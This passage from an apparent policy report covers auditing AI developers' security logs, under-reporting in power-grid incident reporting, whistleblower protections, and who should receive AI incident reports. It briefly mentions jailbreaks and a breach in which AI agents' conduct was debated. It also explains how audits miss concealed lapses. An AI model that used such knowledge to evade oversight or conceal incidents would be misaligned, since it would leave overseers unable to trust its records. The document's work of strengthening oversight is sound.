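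Earlier counts were also low. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) lists two reports for 2021, eight for 2022, and three each for 2023 and 2024. All 16 concerned attempts that did not meet the rule's definition of a reportable incident.

In the first half of 2025, the industry's overseers received reports of 863 possible violations of all their standards, not just the security ones. The companies' own controls had caught nearly 80 percent of them, or roughly 690, according to NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025). This is encouraging, but the percentage leaves out every violation that nobody found, including any at companies that never searched.

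#### Different thresholds

Most of the gap between 800 and one exists because the two counts measure different things. A company can violate a security standard without any attack, by installing an update late or failing to document a change to a computer's settings. The three security standards with the most violations in early 2025 cover system security, configuration changes, and staff access and training. NERC notes that companies do the work these standards govern very often, so they have many chances to make mistakes. Fewer than 10 percent of the violations that overseers processed in that period posed more than a minimal risk.

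But thresholds don't explain why companies report so few attempted attacks. Until 2021 the incident rule covered only attacks that had compromised or disrupted a task needed for the grid's reliability, and companies reported no incidents in 2015 or 2016. In its order *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (Federal Register, 2018), FERC warned that this threshold might understate the threat and told NERC to include attempts to get through a company's electronic perimeter or into the systems that guard it. The wider rule took effect in January 2021, but the number of reports barely changed.

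#### Good defences

There is some evidence that the companies are well protected. In the three reports from 2024, attackers tried passwords or scanned a network, and the companies kept them out. NERC's *CIP-008-6 Effectiveness Study Summary* (2022), based on past audits and a questionnaire to about 30 companies, found that most had advanced detection tools and trained staff. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*, FERC's audits that fiscal year found that most of the security procedures they examined met the standards, but also found some possible violations.

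Good defences should reduce successful attacks, but the rule also covers failed ones, and better detection tools should, if anything, reveal more of those. It would be surprising if only three power companies had experienced repeated false log-ins and network scans in 2024.

#### Under-reporting

Some companies have clearly reported too little. The rule lets each company define an "attempt", and NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2023) shows that some chose definitions under which they would never have to report an attempt separately. Auditors also found companies that had confirmed malicious software on their systems and not reported it. One argued that its system was not compromised because the software was on an isolated network and could not reach the server it was trying to contact. Another found malicious code in a computer's recycle bin and reasoned that it was harmless until someone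 opened it.

NERC doesn't say how many companies did this, so the scale of under-reporting is unknown. *NERC Cyber Security Incident Reporting Is Obscuring the Truth*, a critical article in Control Global, tries to show it by comparing eight incident reports with 35 occasions when control centres told the Department of Energy that they had completely lost monitoring or control for at least half an hour. The comparison is weak evidence, because a software fault or a broken cable can cause such a loss without any attack.

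Different thresholds therefore account for nearly all of the difference between 800 and one, though under-reporting is probably part of the reason the count of one is below the true number of attempts. In March 2025 NERC was still drafting a minimum definition of an attempt. The authority that oversees AI developers should write that definition before the first report is due, because a company that writes its own can keep its count at zero without lying.

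### Six checks, in order

An outsider can start with records that already exist, then move on to checks that need more access or trust. The figures below are invented.

#### Reconcile the log with access records

Suppose an auditor asks an AI developer for every permission change over 90 days on the folders that hold its model weights. Fourteen changes gave access to someone who was not on the approved list, but the event log has entries for only 11 of them. The company then has to explain the other three to the auditor. It may have a good reason, such as an approval that arrived an hour late.

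Power companies could face the same test. FERC pointed out in 2018 that another standard already required them to record failed log-ins, including blocked ones. An auditor can therefore compare a company's raw records of failed log-ins with the attempts it reported, and ask who decided that the rest did not need to be reported.

Records that a company keeps for other purposes are harder to tidy up before an audit. At Davis-Besse, these were the records of filter changes. At an AI company, they might be alerts sent to on-call engineers, requests to the help desk, or an invoice from a firm that investigates break-ins. If the company paid such a firm in May but the log has no entry for that month, the auditor should ask what the firm was investigating.

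#### Sample systems independently

Some servers may never have kept access records, so the auditor should inspect some systems directly, chosen at random. The auditor should not choose them only from the company's own inventory, which may omit forgotten storage. The cloud provider's bill is a good second source because it covers storage the company has forgotten but still pays for.

If the auditor checks 60 folders at random out of several thousand and finds none open to the wrong people, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the folders are open. (If 5 percent were open, the chance of finding none in 60 checks would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or under 5 percent.) But 5 percent of 3,000 folders is 150. A clean sample is strong evidence against widespread carelessness, but it can miss a single serious exposure, so the auditor should check every folder that holds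 the newest models.

#### Plant test events

The auditor can also create lapses and check whether they appear in the log. She might open a folder of dummy weights to all staff, or have a test account read a dummy checkpoint at 3 a.m. One senior manager should know the plan, so that nobody shuts down real systems in response.

Planting test events helps separate failures of detection from failures of logging. Suppose a tester plants 20 events, the company's monitoring raises an alert for 15, and staff log 12. The monitoring missed five events, so it needs to be improved. Staff didn't log three events that had raised alerts, which calls for a conversation with whoever closed those alerts.

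Planted events can make a company's logging look better than it is if they are easier to spot than real ones, or if staff know that a test is coming. Nuclear plants, for example, learn the date of the NRC's mock attacks in advance. Of the three oversight regimes for AI developers that Mitch and colleagues outline, only the strictest, run by a government agency, includes independent government penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in. The other two rely on regular scans for known weaknesses and periodic third-party audits.

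#### Compare rates across companies

If one developer with 3,000 staff logs 60 lapses a year and another with 2,000 logs four, the first logs 20 for every 1,000 employees and the second logs two. The second company may be more careful, or it may notice fewer of its lapses. An authority can't determine which from the rates alone, but it can use them to decide to send the auditor with the planted events to the second company first.

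NERC treats a high volume of self-reported violations as a sign that a company is good at finding its faults. WECC, which oversees the western grid, is more cautious. Its *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) reports that self-reported security violations rose by 50 percent in four years, and lists stronger internal controls, new versions of the standards and problems shared by related companies among the factors that drive such figures. A rise could therefore mean worse security, better detection or a change in the rules.

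WECC also tracks how long companies take to notice a violation, a measure that is harder to misread. If a log shows that staff found most lapses within days, that suggests they are looking for them. If most entries concern faults that had lasted a year, there are probably many newer faults that nobody has found yet. Missing data can also be informative. In early 2026, WECC took action in three cases against companies that had failed to supply information it had asked for.

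#### Interview staff

An auditor should ask an engineer when she last saw weights in the wrong place, whom she told and what happened next. The auditor can then look for that event in the log. If the auditor asks only whether the company takes security seriously, the engineer will probably say "yes". Interviews should be private, and the auditor should choose whom to see, including night-shift staff, contractors and people who have recently left. If the NRC had interviewed guards at Peach Bottom this way in spring 2007, it might not have needed the video.

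#### Protect whistleblowers

An employee may know about a lapse that left no record and that no auditor thought to ask about. Employee reports are the last check because nobody can schedule them. They depend on someone being willing to take a risk, and a company can reduce that risk most by letting staff report to the authority without going through their own managers.

A regulator that receives such a tip should test it without revealing the source. If somebody reports an open folder, the auditor can check it as part of a larger sample, so the company can't tell which folder prompted the visit.

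### Estimating how much is missing

Suppose a company's log holds 40 lapses for the year. An independent search finds 20, of which 10 are also in the log. The log therefore contains half of what the search found. If it also contains half of everything else, the 40 logged lapses are half of the total, which must be about 80:

40 × 20 / 10 = 80

Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark.

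The log and the search together found 50 different lapses (40 + 20 − 10), so the estimate implies that about 30 more remain unknown. The estimate is loose because it rests on only ten matches. A standard margin of error puts the total number of lapses between about 50 and just over 100.

The method assumes that a lapse in the log is no more likely than any other to turn up in the search, but in practice it usually is more likely. Both the staff and the auditor can easily find a folder open to 3,000 people, while both will struggle to detect a copy of the weights taken from a running server's memory. The easy lapses tend to appear in both the log and the search, which makes the log look more complete than it is. If there are another 40 lapses that neither can find, the figures stay the same, but the true total is 120 and the log holds only a third of them.

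Errors in the comparison can push the estimate either way, as these variations show.

| What happens | In the log | Found by the search | In both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 40 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Neither the staff nor the auditor can see another 40 lapses | 40 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 120 |
| The company learns what the search found and adds it to the log before the comparison | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
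| The auditor fails to recognise five matching entries because the descriptions differ | 40 | 20 | 5 | 160 | 80 |

If a company added the lapses an auditor found to its log before the two were compared, the log would appear complete. To prevent this, the auditor should copy the log before starting the search. Entries that give the file, machine and dates make the opposite error less likely, in which the auditor counts one lapse as two.

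It also helps if the auditor uses different search methods from the company's. If the company finds lapses mainly through a weekly permission scan, the auditor will probably learn little from running the same scan. Interviews and a check of backup disks would cover places the scan does not.

The estimate counts lapses but doesn't account for their severity. Forty missing entries about late permission reviews matter less than one about an unexplained read of a checkpoint. The estimate also can't show whether staff hid the missing lapses or never noticed them, so an authority should not fine a company based on the estimate alone. It could reasonably use the estimate to decide how soon to return.

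### Who could check an AI developer

Each of these checks needs someone with access to the company and no stake in the result. Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. How much those audits reveal about security lapses will depend on what the auditors are allowed to inspect. An auditor who only compares a company's written policy with the law could approve a company whose log leaves out many incidents.

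In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out any significant deception by the company. They recommend level 1, which matches the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general. For the most advanced developers, they suggest level 2 as a near-term goal, which would give auditors more access to internal information and make them less reliant on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

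A company that deliberately leaves lapses out of its event log is deceiving its auditor, and under this grading only the level that nobody can yet reach would rule that out. A level 2 audit could still do much of the work above, including reconciliation, random samples and interviews. It could catch a careless company and make concealment harder for a dishonest one. An outsider who reads that a developer has passed an audit should therefore ask which level it was before relying on the result.

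Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, with new reviews after serious incidents and automated monitoring between reviews. This suits security because a permission check done in January doesn't cover a folder created in March. Auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Keeping auditors independent is harder, because the company normally pays its auditor. The paper recommends publishing financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a market for these audits,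 so the details of the proposal need close scrutiny. But the record of self-attestation in defence and health care supports the paper's main argument.

#### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who is present all year could see an alert on the day it arrives and check a month later whether it was logged, while an annual auditor sees only the records that remain at the time of the audit.

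So far the pledges are better documented than any results. Their value will depend on whether evaluators can read the event log and the raw access records, choose their own questions, and publish their findings or report them to an authority without the company's permission. The freedom to choose questions matters because OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to a single week in July when they examined the Hugging Face breach. The company can also end a voluntary arrangement whenever it becomes uncomfortable. An authority could reduce that risk by requiring developers to announce within days that they have removed an evaluator or restricted its access.

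#### Legal protection for insiders

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors on the reports every quarter.

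The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer probably qualifies, but a researcher who happens to find an open folder may not. Beal's counterpart, a guard or tester employed by a contractor, would be in an even weaker position. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider group of employees if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. But leaving a folder open may violate only the company's own policy, and the same may be true of omitting it from a log that no law requires.

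The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, goes further. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and they may go straight to an authority without telling the company first. If the company later dismisses or demotes someone who reported, it has to prove that it had another reason. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions and attempts to conceal a breach, and leaving an entry out of a log could be such an attempt. The underlying duty again limits the protection, because the Act does not clearly require a developer to log every lapse. An engineer who reports that a colleague deleted an entry is protected only if she had reasonable grounds to think that the information concerned a breach of the Act.

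A developer could close much of this gap by promising employees and contractors, in their contracts, that they may report any omission from the event log to a named authority, regardless of any confidentiality agreement. A company that keeps its log honestly would give up very little by making this promise.

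## Choosing who receives the reports and protecting what they contain

A developer that makes this promise has to choose which authority to name, and somebody has to choose which authority receives the company's own reports. Suppose the company reports that the servers holding its model weights have stopped keeping access records and that the repair will take another week. The regulator can make sure somebody watches outbound traffic until then, and other developers can check their own servers for the same fault. But a thief who obtained the report would know which company to attack and how long the gap would last. A rival could show it to the company's customers, and a shareholder's lawyer could use it as evidence of carelessness.

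### How four industries handle sensitive reports

#### Aviation

US pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and cabin crew can report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration brought NASA in because it recognised that its own role as an enforcer would discourage people from trusting the system, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

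Under the process described in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the reporter's name and contact details are on a separate strip of the form. NASA staff can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions, but they then stamp it with the time and return it without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the people involved before sending any urgent warnings to the FAA. The reporting system receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*.

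If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it. But it won't fine the reporter or suspend their certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

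The returned strip shows that the reporter filed a report, and when. The FAA may not use the reports themselves for enforcement unless they concern crimes or accidents. NASA forwards those reports with the names still attached. The FAA wrote in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

An AI version could copy both the neutral recipient and the exclusions. A confirmed theft of model weights resembles an accident, so the recipient should pass it to the authorities with the company's name. The recipient would also have to check reports, which *ASRS Database Online* states NASA doesn't do. Checking matters more when a single developer reports a faulty storage tool than when forty pilots complain about the same confusing runway sign.

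#### Nuclear power

The NRC restricts details of a plant's security, such as guard routes and alarm layouts, as "Safeguards Information". This material isn't classified, but readers must need it for their work and pass a background check. The NRC still publishes the cover letters of its security inspection reports, so the public can learn that inspectors found a violation at a named plant, or that the NRC took enforcement action, but not which fence or camera was at fault.

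This division would suit AI developers well, because outsiders could see which companies had repeated incidents. A legislature would probably have to create the restricted category first, since an agency can't ignore a public records law. The authority should also wait until the company has repaired the fault before publishing a notice, because even a vague one helps thieves find it.

#### Electricity

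NERC runs the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center but keeps it separate from its enforcement staff. A power company can send the centre a suspicious email or a sample of malicious software, and the centre can warn other power companies without telling the staff who impose penalties.

The separation doesn't guarantee that companies will report, since the compulsory incident reports also go to the centre and remain rare. With AI developers, the separation might be harder to maintain, because an authority with few experts would be tempted to use the same people for advice and investigations.

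#### Health care

The US health department publishes every breach that affects 500 or more people. Its online list gives the organisation's name, the number of people affected, the type of breach and where the data was, such as on a laptop or in email. The list doesn't explain how to repeat the attack.

A similar list of confirmed weight thefts would be useful, since many people might have to prepare for misuse of the stolen model. Naming companies for near misses would be a mistake, because it would discourage them from reporting.

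### Too few developers to stay anonymous

A pilot who reports mishearing an altitude could be any of hundreds of thousands of people. But if only six AI developers take part in a reporting system, a reader at one of them can rule out their own company, which leaves five candidates. A mention of custom-built chips might rule out three more, and the name of a cloud provider might leave only one. Engineers who have moved between these companies may also recognise a former employer's tools.

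Totals can identify companies too. If an authority announces that developers reported three unexplained reads of model weights last quarter, a company that reported two of them knows that another developer reported the third.

The authority can make it harder to guess which developer filed a report by publishing once a year, leaving out descriptions of machines, and combining developers' figures with those of cloud companies. Rivals may still identify a developer, and the authority should tell developers this from the start. Because of this risk, rules on how recipients may use a report are more dependable than removing the developer's name.

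### Why the collection itself needs protection

In January 2024 an intruder got into the online system where CISA kept chemical plants' vulnerability assessments and security plans. CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that the intruder had copied any, but it still had to warn the plants that someone might have had access to their files.

A collection of AI developers' reports could be equally tempting. Suppose the authority receives the 620 reports a year estimated earlier, each describing a different weakness. If repairs take 30 days on average, the collection will contain about 50 unrepaired weaknesses at any time. If they take 90 days, it will contain about 150.

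*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating any such sharing system as a high-value asset, because a break-in could increase the risk that the system is meant to reduce. Besides guarding the reports well, the authority can collect less information. A first report could give the type of failure, its seriousness and the expected repair date, while file locations, account names and network diagrams stay at the company, where inspectors can read them. Once inspectors have confirmed a repair, the authority could delete most of the technical details and keep the cause and dates. It would need much more information to investigate an actual theft, but thefts should be rare.

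### What to share, and when

Other developers need some information before the affected company has finished its repairs.

| When to share | What to share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Attack methods, temporary protections and indicators, which are traces an attacker leaves | The address of a fake sign-in page that captures passwords |
| After the repair | The exact weakness, the product that has it and why the usual protection failed | A storage tool that opens new folders to all staff under certain settings |
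| Only in aggregate | Numbers of lapses, their causes and how long companies took to notice them | Half of last year's lapses began with a permission that was too wide |

The recipient sometimes has to share warnings later or sooner than usual. Police who are watching a thief may want to hold back an indicator for a few days, because the thief will probably switch to another address once developers block the first. But if attackers are already exploiting a weakness, waiting for the repair mainly keeps defenders uninformed, so the recipient should immediately tell developers which product to switch off.

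#### One near miss, written three ways

The nightly transfer that failed on a full disk shows how the same facts can serve different readers. The company names and details below are invented. The developer, Fernhill, sends this report to the regulator:

> At 02:00 on 14 April, a scheduled job tried to send a 2 TB checkpoint of an unreleased model to our supplier, Dunmore Data. Dunmore's server rejected the file before receiving any of it because its disk was too full. The job copies every folder that is open to all staff, and an engineer had opened the checkpoint's folder to all staff by mistake the day before. We discovered the attempt at 08:20 and stopped the job at 08:35. Four similar jobs are still running, and we will finish checking them by 17 April. Inspectors can read the access records at our office.

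The regulator sends other developers a warning the same day:

Developers should check whether any scheduled job copies shared folders to a supplier. At one developer, such a job tried to send out model weights after somebody gave all staff access to a folder. The transfer failed only because the supplier's disk was full. Developers should pause these jobs until they have excluded every folder of weights, and search their records for large transfers that failed.

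The public version comes out after inspectors have tested the repair:

> A developer reported that an automated process had tried to send model weights to a supplier. No weights left the company, but only because the supplier's disk was full. The company now blocks such transfers, and our inspectors have tested the block.

The sentence about the four remaining jobs is the most useful to a thief, so only the regulator receives it. Other developers can act on the warning, which doesn't name Fernhill, Dunmore or the model. The full disk appears in all three versions because readers might otherwise think Fernhill's safeguards had worked.

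### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The largest developers already have a private exchange. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the three kinds of information it covers:

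- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and ways to corrupt training data
- **Threats** of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including likely attackers, their methods and indicators
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act on its own

Forum members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which include detecting attacks, testing models and fixing their own weak points. The Forum has also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell one another. The limits on use will be hard to enforce because engineers can't forget what they learned about a rival's servers from its warning.

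In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May it said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gave no examples that an outsider could check.

News of an attempt to steal model weights would fit the category of threats. But the agreement is voluntary, and xAI is not among the six members. All four developers known to have been affected by Irregular's faulty test environment are members. The Forum published both accounts before that case became public, so readers can't tell from them whether members warned one another.

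Gekker and colleagues see gaps in the Forum's membership, its depth on security and its arrangements for day-to-day sharing. They propose a dedicated centre for AI, like those in finance and energy. The experts they consulted ranked better sharing of information and incidents second among the priorities for AI security. Some of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which discloses that it could profit from the recommendations.

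Mitch and colleagues are more cautious about a new centre and would create one only if developers clearly wanted it. They cite a 2019 survey in which only 17 percent of respondents called such centres their main source of threat information.

### RAND's four models

Besides three oversight regimes, Mitch and colleagues describe a fourth option in which companies regulate themselves with government help. Each would handle reports differently.

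| Model | Who receives reports | What developers send | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department | Significant incidents within 72 hours, and a quarterly summary of lesser ones | Uses them to decide whom to inspect; publishes an annual report without developers' names |
| Authorisation for federal use | A new office within FedRAMP, the federal cloud programme | Security incidents, as a condition of keeping the authorisation | Reviews the repair plan; can suspend the authorisation and warn agencies that use the models |
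| Industry certification | A consortium of developers and security experts | Security incidents, promptly | May order a new review or audit; publishes which models are certified |
| Self-regulation with government help | A lead federal agency, and other developers | Whatever they choose to share | Removes names and passes on the findings |

The government-enforced model would collect the most information, but the institute that received the reports could also fine a developer $100,000 to $500,000 for sending one late. The model would therefore lack the separation between collecting reports and enforcing rules that makes NASA's system attractive. The institute's annual report would omit names, but there are so few developers that readers might still guess them. The institute would separately publish a list of developers that had failed to comply.

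The consortium has a different weakness, which is that its committees would include people from the developers. Independent staff would need to read each report first to keep it from the reporting developer's rivals.

The self-regulation model has a useful procedure for sharing information in both directions. Intelligence agencies would write a declassified summary of a threat, such as a campaign of deceptive emails aimed at AI companies, and the lead agency would send it to developers. The developers would search their systems and report back even if they found nothing, because a negative result suggests where the campaign hasn't reached. The lead agency would then remove the names and send the results to the intelligence agencies.

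### Who should receive the reports

Under California's SB 53, reports go to the state's emergency office, which is experienced in coordinating disaster responses. The law exempts these reports from the state's public records law and lets the office share them with the federal government. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary, but so few incidents qualify that the summary might describe a single company. Arnold and Llerena worry that reports held by a state agency with limited authority will require effort from companies and bring little benefit. They also point out that some state laws restrict sharing assessments of how developers use models internally.

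The EU AI Office has more legal power and relevant staff, but it can also fine the company that reports. Under Article 78(5) of the AI Act, the Commission and member states can share confidential information with countries outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement with those countries. Without one, US officials might know less about a theft from a US company than officials in Brussels do.

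The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, is the most obvious federal candidate to receive reports. It already evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers, and it sits in the Commerce Department, which would receive reports under Moran's bill. Mitch and colleagues think that CAISI would need more staff to run a compliance regime, and that CISA or the National Security Agency might be better at work that depends on intelligence. The White House framework doesn't settle who should receive reports. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, people familiar with the framework said it leaves open how companies should engage with the government before releasing a model.

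An industry forum can spread a warning quickly among people who understand it, but its members share an interest in avoiding bad publicity. A neutral third party would play a role closer to NASA's. A US national laboratory might be suitable, since some already protect nuclear secrets. It would have no power to demand reports, and it would need stable funding. There have been worries about cuts even to NASA's system, though AOPA was told that a recent review was routine.

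For US developers, two recipients would probably work best. A federal body would receive every legally required report, with the company's name. A neutral third party would collect voluntary reports of minor lapses, combine them with lessons from the required reports, and warn other developers. The third party would have to forward any confirmed theft to the federal body, so a company couldn't use the confidential channel to avoid its legal duty to report. Dixon and Frase would add an independent board to investigate the causes of major AI incidents, as accident boards do in transport.

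### How much the public should learn

Arnold and Llerena use the Hugging Face breach to argue for openness. Academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors examined the known facts in public and asked questions that the company hadn't answered. Arnold and Llerena expect this scrutiny to improve the investigation substantially. They also want governments to be able to warn companies that have the same vulnerability. They accept that publication can leak intellectual property or help attackers, and would let companies anonymise and aggregate some reports.

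The Frontier Model Forum argues for confidentiality on the grounds that companies share knowledge because they trust one another, and will stop if sharing exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It therefore wants to keep sharing separate from compulsory reporting, and considers voluntary channels generally better for near misses. It also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they are set on the assumption that a company has already found the root cause.

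Stricter reporting would burden the Forum's members, but the concern about trust is reasonable. A law could address it by stating that telling the Forum about an event does not change whether a company must report it. A company would then have to report a theft whether or not it had warned its rivals.

Much of what the public needs to know is of little use to a thief. The debate about Hugging Face was largely about what the agents did and how OpenAI responded, and people could take part without a list of unrepaired weaknesses. An authority could promptly publish the company's name and the basic facts of any confirmed weight theft, and publish near misses without names after the repair. It could also set a limit of, say, 90 days, after which it would have to publish a short account of the near miss or explain the delay, so that a slow repair couldn't keep the incident secret indefinitely.
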